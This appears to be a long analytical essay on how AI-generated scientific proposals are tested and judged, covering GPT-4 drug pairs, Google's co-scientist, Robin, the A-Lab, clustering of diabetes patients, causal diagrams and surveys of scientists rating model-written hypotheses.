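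This is less impressive than it sounds. One of the positive controls scored −2.59, worse than nine of GPT-4's 12 pairs, so beating it means little. GPT-4 had also chosen the controls, and Abdel-Rehim and colleagues concede that it might have been wiser to choose them themselves. The study also had no randomly chosen pairs for comparison. Twelve of the 18 drugs in GPT-4's pairs were toxic to the cancer cells by themselves, and one of the most toxic, the alcoholism drug disulfiram, appeared in four pairs. Without knowing how often random pairs of such drugs score above zero, it is hard to say how much GPT-4 contributed. The scores were also small. The highest average was 4.83, and by the usual convention anything between −10 and 10 suggests that two drugs merely add to each other's effects.

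The highest-scoring pair combined the antifungal drug itraconazole with the blood-pressure drug atenolol. GPT-4 proposed that itraconazole would disrupt the membranes of the cancer cells. Itraconazole damages fungal membranes by blocking production of ergosterol, which human cells don't make. Yet GPT-4 answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly whether mammalian cells make ergosterol. The experiment measured only whether the two drugs worked together, so the pair passed even though the stated reason for it was wrong. Anyone who took the score as support for the mechanism, and used the mechanism to choose the next drug, would be misled.

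In a second round, the researchers gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and tested four new pairs it suggested, three of which had positive scores. They also retested three of the first-round pairs, and all three had positive scores again. However, one of them, disulfiram with the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, had a bigger combined effect on the cancer cells in the first round but on the healthy cells in the second. The researchers did not retest the itraconazole pair, so the study's best result is among its least secure. When they asked for a final set of suggestions, GPT-4 recommended three pairs, including one that had failed in the first round.

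### The co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's co-scientist, the system that suggested liver targets to Peltz, was also tested on a microbiology question about cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell, but to get into a new cell it needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Phages usually infect only a narrow range of hosts, so José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wondered how the same cf-PICIs had reached very different species.

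According to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the team deliberately tested Google's AI co-scientist on a question they had already explored. They had found in the laboratory that cf-PICIs can use tails from many kinds of phage, but had not published the result. After two days, the co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was the same.

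Here the experiment came before the machine's proposal. The hypothesis about tails is well supported, but by the Imperial team's own work. The team tested whether the system could reach a conclusion that had not yet been published, and that depends on how much had already been published.

The material given to the co-scientist included the team's 2023 paper on how cf-PICIs steal phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The co-scientist therefore had much less to work out than the first reports suggested. Penadés has said that everything was already published in separate pieces and that the system put them together.

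The *Nature* version, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describes the system as working "with only minimal background information". This is compatible with Penadés's account, since one short paper can contain most of an answer. The system may also have done well because it did not account for the limitation that had held the researchers back, in which case its answer was useful but partly due to luck. The best comparison is probably Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, which he found by connecting published facts. Running the system again without the 2023 paper would show how much it relied on that paper.

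Even so, the proposal would have been useful before the laboratory did its experiments, because a ranking with this hypothesis at the top would have led the researchers to run the right experiment first. But they had spent over ten years thinking about the problem, and posing the question well is a large part of the work.

### Robin

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, automates more of the work. It combines AI agents that search the literature with one that analyses data. Its developers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina swallow and break down more waste, a process called phagocytosis, and selected drugs that might have this effect. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists two hits from the laboratory tests, the glaucoma drug ripasudil and a compound called KL001. Robin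 also proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and its analysis of the results pointed to the gene ABCA1 as a possible mechanism.

The developers' claims became more modest between the original announcement and the *Nature* version. In the announcement, FutureHouse's *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, they said they had automated "the key intellectual steps of the entire scientific process" and could propose and pre-clinically validate treatments for any human disease. In the *Nature* abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026) reproduces, they call the approach "semi-autonomous" and the drugs "promising therapeutic candidates". *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) mentions further validation in retinal cells taken directly from human tissue.

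The more modest wording fits the evidence, because the idea of treating the disease with ripasudil depends on a chain of claims:

1. Ripasudil increases phagocytosis in cultured retinal cells.
2. It does the same in a living eye, at a safe dose.
3. More phagocytosis slows the disease.

The cell experiments tested the first claim, which could have failed the test. They are only weak evidence for the second and do not test the third. Many drugs that work in a dish do nothing for patients. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers say such treatments would need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

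Critics on social media objected that the idea was obvious in retrospect. The developers told The Scientist, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that it was not yet the bold leap some people expect from AI, but that this would matter little to patients if the drug worked. That seems right about treatment. Originality matters more to a scientist deciding whether to use such a system, because the system saves little time if it proposes something any specialist would have thought of in an afternoon.

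Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which reviews the previous year, describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short and mentions the co-scientist's results in three biomedical areas.

### The A-Lab and its diffraction patterns

Robin analysed its own experimental data, which gives experts one fewer chance to notice that something is wrong. A dispute in materials science shows why this can matter.

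The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 that computer models had predicted to be stable. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. An instrument fired X-rays at each product to record its diffraction pattern, a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. A machine-learning model identified the compounds in each pattern, and another program adjusted their structures to fit the peaks. An attempt counted as a success if the target compound seemed to make up most of the powder.

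Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave and other chemists and materials scientists re-analysed the patterns in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials (Griffin, 2025, *Google’s latest AI upgrade gives scientists superpowers*). In some of the automated fits, the calculated peaks did not match the measured ones.

Leeman and colleagues judged that around two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. A model might predict a compound in which two metals, A and B, occupy separate positions in a repeating arrangement. In a real powder, A and B often share the same positions at random. This disordered version has the same ingredients in the same proportions, and chemists may have known about it for decades. Its diffraction pattern can be very similar to that of the predicted compound. The main difference is that ordering usually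 produces some extra peaks, which can be faint when A and B scatter X-rays about equally.

The robots had made real powders and the instrument had recorded real patterns, but the step that interpreted a pattern as the new compound lacked expert judgement. The software checked whether the target could account for the peaks. An experienced crystallographer would also have checked whether a known material could account for them equally well, and looked for the extra peaks that only the ordered compound should produce. The robot scientist Adam made a similar mistake when it concluded that a yeast gene encoded a glutaminase, because its model did not contain the alternative explanation.

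Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied publicly that the laboratory had made compounds with the right ingredients, but he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, because making a chosen composition without human help is an achievement. However, it does not support the claim that the compounds were new, which depended on how their atoms were arranged.

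A separate dispute concerned the predictions themselves. Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* recounts that DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted crystal structures in 2023, and that materials scientists who examined them replied that the work "does not report any new materials". The disagreement is partly about the word "material", which those critics reserve for a compound with some demonstrated use. But no laboratory could have settled the matter by making all 2.2 million candidates.

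### Choosing what to test

The cases differ in who decided what to test as well as in how the tests turned out.

| System | Proposal | Who chose what to test | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | A position for every atom | Crystallographers, for their own reasons | Electron density maps | 10% of very confident positions off by more than 2 Å |
| GPT-4 | 12 drug pairs | GPT-4, since the laboratory tested every pair | Cultured breast cells | Five positive scores, three above both controls |
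| Co-scientist | cf-PICIs use many phages' tails | The Imperial team, before consulting the system | Genomic and laboratory experiments | Supported, but partly in print already |
| Robin | Ripasudil for a retinal disease | Robin selected the drugs | Cultured retinal cells | More phagocytosis, with no test yet in patients |
| A-Lab | 58 predicted compounds | The researchers, using computer predictions | X-ray diffraction, read by software | 41 claimed, none new on re-analysis |

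In everyday research, scientists seem to share this decision with AI more at some stages than at others. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked it what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked for help to refine or evaluate it.

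The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl have modelled the choice as "prioritised search". A predictive model scores a large set of candidates, and a laboratory tests them from the highest score down until it succeeds or stops. The model helps if it puts more of the good candidates near the top, even if it is wrong about particular ones.

Suppose there are 10,000 candidate molecules, 1% of them would work, and the laboratory can afford 100 tests. Testing 100 at random finds one good molecule on average. If 20% of the 100 top-ranked molecules are good (this share is called the precision at the top), testing those finds 20:

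expected hits = number of tests × precision among the candidates tested

The model makes the laboratory twenty times as productive, even though it is wrong about four fifths of the molecules it ranks highest. However, 80 of the 100 good molecules remain unidentified.

A ranking also makes each positive result more likely to be correct. Suppose the laboratory's test passes every good molecule and 5% of the bad ones. Among 100 random molecules, it would pass the one good molecule and about five bad ones, so about a sixth of the positive results would be correct. Among the 100 top-ranked molecules, it would pass 20 good ones and four bad ones, so five sixths would be correct.

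If a machine produces ten times as many candidates and the number of tests stays the same, the outcome depends on the quality of the extra candidates. The calculation here assumes that the scores of good and bad molecules follow two bell curves of equal width. To give 20% precision in the example above, the curve for good molecules must lie about 1.56 standard deviations higher. The results below use the same gap.

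| Candidates | Good ones among them | Tests | Expected hits | Good ones left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 29 | 71 |
| 100,000, with 1% of the extra ones good | 1,000 | 100 | 45 | 955 |
| 100,000, with 0.1% of the extra ones good | 190 | 100 | 11 | 179 |

If the new candidates are as good as the old ones, hits rise from 20 to 45, because the laboratory now picks the highest scorers from a much longer list. If only one in a thousand of the new candidates is good, hits fall to 11, although the list contains almost twice as many good molecules as before. So many candidates are bad that a large number score high by luck and push good ones out of the top 100. In both cases, more good molecules go untested than before.

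More testing also helps, but the second hundred tests add only nine hits because the laboratory has already tested the best-ranked candidates. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl similarly conclude that laboratories may miss much of the potential gain from AI unless they also invest in testing.

A laboratory that tests only top-ranked candidates never learns how many good ones the ranking missed. It could use ten of its tests on candidates from further down the list, but if fewer than 1% of those are good, all ten would probably fail whether the ranking was excellent or mediocre. Experts who know why a model might undervalue some kind of molecule can choose these extra tests much better than random selection would.

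### The backlog of untested hypotheses

There is some evidence that ideas are already accumulating faster than scientists can test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) reported a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing.

Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports further results from the survey and interviews Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study. Of the scientists surveyed, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years. Nearly a quarter said that physical experiments or data collection held them back, and closer to a third said so in the physical sciences and engineering. Scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI on average, but nearly half of those who saved time spent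 more than a quarter of that time verifying the output.

The study is a first snapshot of scientists' own impressions, so it depends on how well they remember their earlier work. It also can't separate the effect of AI from other causes of a backlog, such as a cut in laboratory funding. Most of the researchers behind it work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI tools to scientists, although a growing backlog is not an especially flattering result for the companies.

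The more basic difficulty is that a longer backlog may be good or bad. In the example with 100,000 candidates, more good molecules were left untested both when the laboratory's hits rose to 45 and when they fell to 11. To tell these situations apart, researchers would need to know how good the waiting hypotheses are. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine this, though he suspects many are worth considering. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question AI agents raise for science policymakers and funders.

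The problem is smaller in fields where a computer can do the testing, such as mathematics, where a proof checker can verify a theorem. Elsewhere, laboratories have to choose which proposals to test, so they rely on scientists' ratings of untested ideas. These choices may be biased toward caution. About half of the scientists in the survey said that AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work.

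Ranking experiments by their chance of success would have the same effect. Suppose two experiments cost the same, but one has a 40% chance of a result worth 1 unit and the other has a 5% chance of a result worth 20. The first is eight times as likely to succeed, but the second is worth more on average (1 unit against 0.4). A model that predicts only which experiments will work would rank the first one higher, so someone also has to judge what each result would be worth.

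## Clusters and causal diagrams shown to decision-makers

A laboratory can test a proposed drug by seeing what it does to cells. Clusters and causal diagrams are harder to check because there is often no known correct answer to compare them with. Nobody knows in advance how many kinds of a disease there are, or everything that causes it. Doctors, officials and patients may still have to use these clusters and diagrams to make decisions.

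### Groups made from random numbers

K-means, one of the most common clustering methods, divides data into however many groups the user chooses, without checking whether the data contain separate groups. It places one centre per group among the data, assigns each case to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

Suppose someone gives 1,000 imaginary patients an age score and a weight score by picking random numbers from 0 to 100, then uses k-means to sort them into four groups. K-means will usually split them into roughly equal groups: young and light, young and heavy, old and light, and old and heavy. Each group's average scores will be near 25 or 75, and group membership will account for about three quarters of the variation in the scores. A doctor could easily name and explain each group, even though a patient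 with an age score of 49 has much more in common with one who scores 51 than with one who scores 1.

One way to check whether the groups are real is to run the program on random data with the same range and see whether the groups in the actual data are tighter than those in the random data. A significance test on age or weight doesn't help, because the program used those scores to form the groups, so they are bound to differ.

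### How often people see patterns in noise

People also find patterns in noise without a clustering program. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often this happens when people explore data with charts. They gave 28 students, all of whom had taken some statistics, up to 15 minutes with a dataset about shoppers or sleepers and asked them to report "any reliable observations". The researchers had generated the data with correlations between some pairs of variables and none between the rest, so they knew which findings were true.

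The students reported 155 insights, and on average only 37.5% of each student's insights were correct (Zgraggen, 2018, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*). Nearly all the errors were false alarms. Students were wrong 74% of the time when they said they had found something, but almost always right when they said there was nothing to find.

Part of the problem is the number of charts people look at. Zgraggen gives the example of a charity worker who looks through ten years of donor data and notices that unusually many new donors gave again after the year the charity offered a free USB drive. The data are random, but a test of that year alone gives a p-value of 0.028, which looks significant. Correcting for all ten comparisons raises it to 0.306.

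Formal tests would have removed most of the students' errors. Testing the insights on the same data reduced the share of false findings to 11%. Testing them on fresh data reduced it to about 5 or 6%, and so did correcting for every comparison the students had made, including those they never reported. To make that correction, the researchers had to review recordings of each session with the student and use eye-tracking data to work out what the student had looked at.

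*To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) points out that this line of criticism treats exploring charts as a rough kind of hypothesis testing. Someone who only wants ideas to test later can tolerate many false ones, and about a quarter of the students mentioned wanting to verify an insight. But the instructions called for reliable observations, so it seems fair to count the errors.

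Another objection is that the students lost nothing by being wrong. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) paid 180 people according to the quality of their decisions. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 graphs at a time, each showing the profits of 20 shops in a region, and picked the regions where the average shop made money. The payments rewarded people for keeping false findings to about 25%. People whose graphs showed the uncertainty in the average had rates of false findings of 34% or 39%, depending on the type of graph. Those who saw only the raw data did worse than a standard test with no correction for the number of graphs. The equivalent figure from the earlier experiment is 74%, not the 60% that Sarma and colleagues use for comparison, which is roughly the share of all insights that were wrong. Incentives and better graphs probably help, but the tasks were too different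 to show how much.

### Five kinds of diabetes

Researchers have applied clustering to many diseases, hoping to find subtypes that need different treatment. The best-known example is a 2018 study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, which used k-means on the records of 8,980 Swedish adults with diabetes. *New approach to optimize therapy in type 2 diabetes mellitus* lists the study's six measurements: an antibody that indicates autoimmune disease, age at diagnosis, body mass index, long-term blood sugar, and estimates of how much insulin the patient makes and how strongly the body resists it. Ahlqvist and colleagues called the five resulting groups severe autoimmune, severe insulin-deficient, severe insulin-resistant, mild obesity-related and mild age-related diabetes.

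The groups have replicated well. *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes* counts 22 studies that found the same four non-autoimmune groups and 12 that replicated links between the groups and outcomes such as eye disease, kidney disease and death. However, the sizes of the groups vary a lot. *Subgroups of adult-onset diabetes* reproduced all five groups among 541 Ghanaians, but 73% of the patients fell into the obesity-related group.

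The groups also depend on what doctors measure. *Characterisation of type 2 diabetes subgroups and their association with ethnicity* used general practice records from East London, which rarely include the insulin measurements, and found three groups. One was the mild age-related group, but that name described its members poorly. South Asian patients in it had developed diabetes 22 years earlier than white patients, and Black patients 16 years earlier.

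In *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019) asked whether the clusters predict anything that simpler measurements don't. They recreated the five clusters among 4,351 people in a drug trial. According to the summary in *Type 2 Diabetes*, the clusters did differ in how fast blood sugar worsened, in kidney disease and in response to drugs. But age at diagnosis alone predicted how fast blood sugar worsened about as well as the clusters did, and a standard measure of kidney function predicted kidney disease better. A simple model using sex, age at diagnosis, body mass index and blood sugar also predicted patients' response to treatment better than the clusters did.

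In *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine*, Aoki and colleagues found something similar in another trial. They measured how often a method ranks two patients' risks in the right order, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For heart disease, the subtypes scored 0.56, against 0.57 for a crude three-level risk score. For kidney disease, they scored 0.54, against 0.62 for a standard classification. The patients had already had diabetes for nearly nine years on average, so this is a somewhat unfair test of subtypes meant for people at diagnosis.

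The imaginary patients help explain these results. If the risk of kidney disease rises steadily with age, the two older groups will have a much higher average risk than the two younger ones, so the groups will seem to predict the disease. But the age score predicts it better, because the groups don't distinguish a score of 51 from a score of 99. The groups made from random numbers would pass most of the tests people apply to disease subtypes.

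| Test | Four groups made from random numbers | Five diabetes clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Do new data give similar groups? | Yes | Yes, in many studies |
| Do the groups have different outcomes? | Yes, if the outcome depends on age or weight | Yes |
| Do they respond differently to treatment? | Yes, if the response depends on age or weight | Yes |
| Do they predict better than a simple model of the measurements? | No | No, according to Dennis and colleagues |

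Replication is worth requiring because a grouping that appears in only one dataset is of little use. But replication can't show that the groups are distinct types, because the same method will divide the same continuous range in roughly the same places every time. Comparing how well group membership and simple measurements predict risk is much more informative. If there were distinct types, with a jump in risk between them, group membership could predict risk better than a formula in which risk changes smoothly.

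A cluster is most useful to a doctor when it helps them choose a treatment, for example if its members do better on one drug while other patients do better on another. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients to have their treatment chosen either by cluster or by a simple model, then comparing the results.

Clusters may have other uses. A label is easier to remember than several formulas, and a group with its own biological cause would be worth knowing about even if it predicted no better. The autoimmune group is the clearest example, but *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features* explains that the presence of the antibody defines this group, so a doctor can identify it with one blood test.

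### What a causal diagram assumes

A causal discovery program takes a table of data and draws arrows from causes to effects. One common kind begins by linking every pair of variables. It then removes a link if the two variables are unrelated, or if they become unrelated when it holds other variables fixed. Suppose exercise affects blood sugar only through weight. Exercise and blood sugar will be correlated overall but not among people of the same weight, so the program removes the direct link between them.

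The program then adds arrowheads where the data allow. For example, rain and a sprinkler can both wet a lawn. The two may be unrelated, but if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on. When two unrelated variables become related once a third is fixed, the program infers that both cause the third. It can't determine the directions of the links in a simple chain this way, so it may leave them without arrowheads.

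The arrows show real causes only if certain assumptions hold, mainly that the data include every common cause of the variables, no effect feeds back into its own cause, and no two effects cancel out exactly. If stress makes people both eat fast food and sleep badly, and the data don't include stress, the program may link fast food to sleep. If exercise reduces weight directly but also increases appetite just enough to offset this, the program will find no relationship and remove the direct link. An expert usually can't tell from the data whether such things have happened, so they have to judge how plausible the assumptions are.

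### Causal diagrams and everyday decisions

Researchers usually evaluate causal discovery programs by how accurately they recover known causes. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) instead tested whether people make better decisions with a correct causal diagram, in four online experiments. They drew the diagrams themselves from standard health and financial advice, in a format similar to the programs' output.

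In the first experiment, 1,718 people advised a student who wanted to avoid gaining weight at college. They could suggest a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends or watching less television. The healthy diet counted as correct because it affects weight most directly. It was chosen by 88.8% of the people who saw only the question, 82.7% of those who also read an explanation of the causes of weight gain, and 80.1% of those who saw the same information as a diagram. People who said the diagram had helped them were no more accurate than those who said it hadn't.

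In the second experiment, 582 people advised a man with type 2 diabetes who was meeting friends at a fast-food restaurant. The best answer combined a salad with a bike ride, since the diagram showed that both diet and exercise matter. Among people without diabetes, including those who cared for someone with it, the diagram raised accuracy from 69.9% to 86.6%. Among people with type 2 diabetes, accuracy was 61.5% without the diagram and 50.0% with it.

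Zheng and colleagues then repeated both questions with new participants and asked how confident they were. On the weight question, the share who were very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% with the diagram. On the diabetes question, which they analysed only for people with no experience of the disease, the share rose from 41.7% to 68.8%. Confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy, which is somewhat reassuring because the diagrams did not generally make people more confident in worse answers.

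The fourth experiment included a new question about diabetes, one about retirement savings, and three about invented situations, such as aliens who can plant thoughts in each other's minds. People answered about 80% of the questions about invented situations correctly, so they could understand the diagrams. On the savings question, causal information lowered accuracy whether or not people had managed a retirement plan.

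| Experiment and question | Participants | Correct without causal information | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, weight | General public | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| 2, diabetes | Without diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| 2, diabetes | With type 2 diabetes | 61.5% (8 of 13) | 50.0% (5 of 10) |
| 3, weight | General public | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| 3, diabetes | No experience of diabetes | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| 4, savings | General public | 70.3% | 58.0% |
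| 4, diabetes | No experience of diabetes | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| 4, diabetes | With type 2 diabetes | 100% (7 of 7) | 41.7% (5 of 12) |

The last column gives results for diagrams in the first three experiments, and for diagrams and text combined in the fourth.

Good evidence shows that causal information can make decisions worse, as the result for weight came from large samples and held up when repeated. The evidence that personal experience is the reason is much weaker. In the second experiment, the drop among people with diabetes could easily be due to chance. The drop in the fourth was statistically significant, but it depends on 19 people, and Zheng and colleagues call that analysis exploratory. Experience with retirement plans made no clear difference. The diabetes diagram in the second experiment was also simpler than the weight diagram, so its simplicity, rather than people's unfamiliarity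 with the subject, may explain why they found it more helpful.

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether experienced people had ignored the diagrams. This seems unlikely, because those people spent about as long on the page as everyone else.

### Simpler diagrams

Later work suggests that the design of the diagram matters a great deal. In *It's Complicated*, Kleinberg and Marsh asked 263 people several questions about body weight. Some saw a large diagram of the causes of weight gain, some saw a small one with only the part relevant to each question, and some saw none. On the three main questions, accuracy was 84% with the small diagrams and 68% with either the large diagram or no diagram. So causal information can help people answer questions about a familiar subject.

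A second experiment with 253 people tested the large diagram with the relevant part coloured orange. Accuracy was 76% with the coloured diagram, 62% with the plain one and 65% with no diagram, though the improvement over no diagram was not quite statistically significant.

A small diagram can also mislead. In one question, a man who wanted to lose weight could add vegetables to his meals or skip television adverts. The adverts affect weight only indirectly, by making people want to eat. With no diagram, 96% of people chose the vegetables. With a small diagram that began with the adverts, only 44% did, and most of the rest chose to skip the adverts. With the large diagram, 85% chose the vegetables. People seem to prefer acting on whatever comes first in a diagram, so trimming a diagram can change their choice by changing which cause comes first.

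This method is also hard to apply to new discoveries. Kleinberg and Marsh could select the relevant part of the diagram because they already knew the right answer. When a program proposes a new diagram, choosing which part to show requires the same judgement that the diagram is supposed to help with.

### What people know and how they reason

Earlier, Zheng and colleagues found that people who thought they knew a lot about diabetes did slightly worse than others on a test of diabetes knowledge. Korshakova and Kleinberg (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams*, examined how actual and perceived knowledge relate to decisions about managing type 2 diabetes. People made better decisions when they knew more, but worse ones when they believed they knew more. Simpler diagrams led to better decisions regardless of what people knew beforehand.

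In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people to explain their answers to four questions about health and money. Causal information again lowered accuracy, from 61.6% without it to 53.5% when it was given as text and 50.1% when it was given as a diagram. People who received it mentioned their own knowledge and experience less often. People who mentioned what they already knew, their experience, or how easy an option would be to carry out were more likely to be right when they had no causal information, but not when they had a diagram.

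A diagram can therefore change people's reasoning without improving it, possibly because people struggle to combine the diagram with what they already believe. Among people who saw a diagram, those who said they had relied only on the information provided were more accurate. Among those who read text, people whose beliefs partly matched it did worse, while those whose beliefs didn't match it at all did better. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers looked for themes in the answers after collecting them and didn't measure what people knew.

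Some of the supposed errors may also have been reasonable. One participant thought exercising a few times a week would be easier to keep up than a healthy diet, which is sensible to consider when advising someone, even if diet has the more direct effect.

### How far the results apply to professionals

All of these participants were members of the public. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, "experience" meant having type 2 diabetes or having made choices about a retirement plan. A diabetes specialist, with years of training and clinical practice, would probably find the questions easy. Since actual knowledge improved people's decisions, specialists might cope with diagrams better than patients do. However, some research on learning suggests that explanations which help beginners can hinder people who already understand a subject. Zheng and colleagues doubted that this explained their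 own results, but it could matter more for specialists. The experiments give good reason to test causal diagrams on professionals before relying on them, though it is hard to predict from these experiments what the tests would show.

The diagrams also contained accepted advice, so nobody had to decide whether to believe them. Making that decision is most of a user's task when a causal discovery program proposes something new. None of these experiments shows whether people would notice a wrong arrow, and many experiments with doctors have used diagnostic AI that gives a probability instead of a causal diagram. A more direct test would give specialists a mostly sound diagram with one wrong arrow and count how many base a treatment on that arrow.

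## How scientists rate machine-generated hypotheses and which ones they pursue

A scientist who reads a machine-generated hypothesis, unlike the people who saw the causal diagrams, has to judge a claim that nobody has settled yet. The backlog of untested hypotheses is growing, so scientists will have to drop most of them without testing them. Researchers have studied how scientists make this choice mainly by asking them to rate ideas, so we need to know how informative those ratings are.

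### A survey of authors

The largest survey asked scientists about hypotheses that AI models had built from the scientists' own papers. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 121,640 preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review). About two thirds were in biology, and the rest were in medicine, social science and chemistry. The procedure had four steps:

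1. A language model extracted each paper's hypotheses, the puzzle it addressed and some factual background.
2. A program discarded any background or puzzle with a sentence too similar to the authors' hypotheses.
3. The researchers gave 26 language models only the background and the puzzle. Each model proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.
4. An author of the paper received five of these hypotheses, selected to differ from each other. The author rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 for willingness to pursue it.

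Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 5,259 (less than 5%) gave usable answers, providing 25,139 sets of ratings. They were similar in age, publications, citations and previous work involving AI to those who didn't respond. However, people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer, and a publication record wouldn't show that. All the respondents also knew that the hypotheses came from AI.

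Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other seven were reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies released them all between late 2023 and 2025, so they are well behind the best current systems. Each model had a single attempt, without the rounds of criticism and revision that a system like Google's co-scientist uses.

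### Predicting that nothing will happen

Most hypotheses predict an effect, but a substantive null hypothesis predicts that an expected effect is absent, for example that speaking two languages does not improve attention and planning once researchers account for family background. It differs from the statistical null hypothesis, the formal assumption of "no difference" that researchers make in almost every significance test, whether or not they believe it.

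Authors proposed substantive nulls in only 0.8% of the papers, but every model did so much less often. Bao and colleagues give exact rates for a random sample of 10,000 papers, including these:

| Source | Papers with at least one null hypothesis, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Authors | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 |
| o3 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 1 |

The reasoning models were among the least likely to propose a null hypothesis, so longer reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors predicted a null, none of the models did. In one example, the authors expected that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not affect their hostility to the other party, while GPT-4o predicted that it would reduce it.

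A program identified the nulls. Its false alarms must be very rare, at least for text written by a model, because it flagged only one paper in 10,000 for o3-mini. When its developers tested it, it misclassified about 5 in 1,000 statements, an error rate that would probably be too high for measuring such low rates if it applied here.

The gap remained when the models received the papers' introductions instead of the short summaries. It also remained for journal articles published in 2026 without preprints, which the models are very unlikely to have seen in training. Authors proposed nulls for about 1.0% of these articles, and no model did so for more than 0.35%.

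Scientists publish positive findings much more readily than negative ones, so the text that models learn from contains few null results. Training models to please users might also make them less likely to predict failure. Bao and colleagues compared three models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. Two proposed 71% and 91% fewer nulls afterwards, while the third proposed 3% more. Bao and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern, but two of the three models showed large drops, so it seems too early to dismiss this training as a cause.

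The comparison may exaggerate the difference between scientists and models, for two reasons. First, the instructions told the models to propose "publishable" and novel hypotheses, and a model that has learned what journals publish would reasonably avoid predicting no effect. Second, the scientists wrote their papers after seeing their results, so some may have found no effect and then written that they had expected none. Registered reports, for which a journal reviews the hypotheses before anyone collects data, would give a fairer comparison.

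Even so, scientists who get their ideas from such models will rarely see a suggestion that an effect they take for granted may not exist. They can partly make up for this by asking whether the opposite of each suggestion would be more interesting. Answering that takes knowledge of the field, because a null result is informative only where people had good reason to expect an effect.

### Variety

The models also differed in how varied their hypotheses were. Bao and colleagues converted each hypothesis into an embedding and measured how widely the embeddings were spread. Hypotheses from the chat models clustered together, even when the models came from different companies. Hypotheses from the reasoning models were more spread out, and their spread did not differ significantly from that of the authors' hypotheses.

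This result is encouraging, but embeddings are a crude measure of scientific variety. Two hypotheses with the same mechanism can look far apart because they mention different proteins. The reasoning models' hypotheses were also as varied as the authors' but included almost no nulls, so a varied set can still leave out a whole kind of hypothesis.

### What the authors wanted to pursue

Bao and colleagues compared each scientist's ratings across the five hypotheses, which removes differences between generous and harsh raters. When a scientist rated a hypothesis one point higher for probability, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher on average, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

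They interpret this as aversion to risk. The preference was strongest in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive. The survey's wording may also partly explain the preference. The lowest probability rating meant that a hypothesis was "incoherent, logically flawed, and very likely to be false", and the highest meant that it "makes sense", so scientists who refused to work on low-rated hypotheses were not necessarily avoiding risk.

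Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, a rise of 0.1 went with 0.13 more points of willingness, even among hypotheses with equal ratings. Similar hypotheses also got different ratings: about 0.34 points more for probability, 0.23 more for feasibility and 0.32 less for novelty. Multiplying these by the weights above gives a rough total:

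0.13 + (0.34 × 0.31) + (0.23 × 0.13) − (0.32 × 0.12) ≈ 0.23

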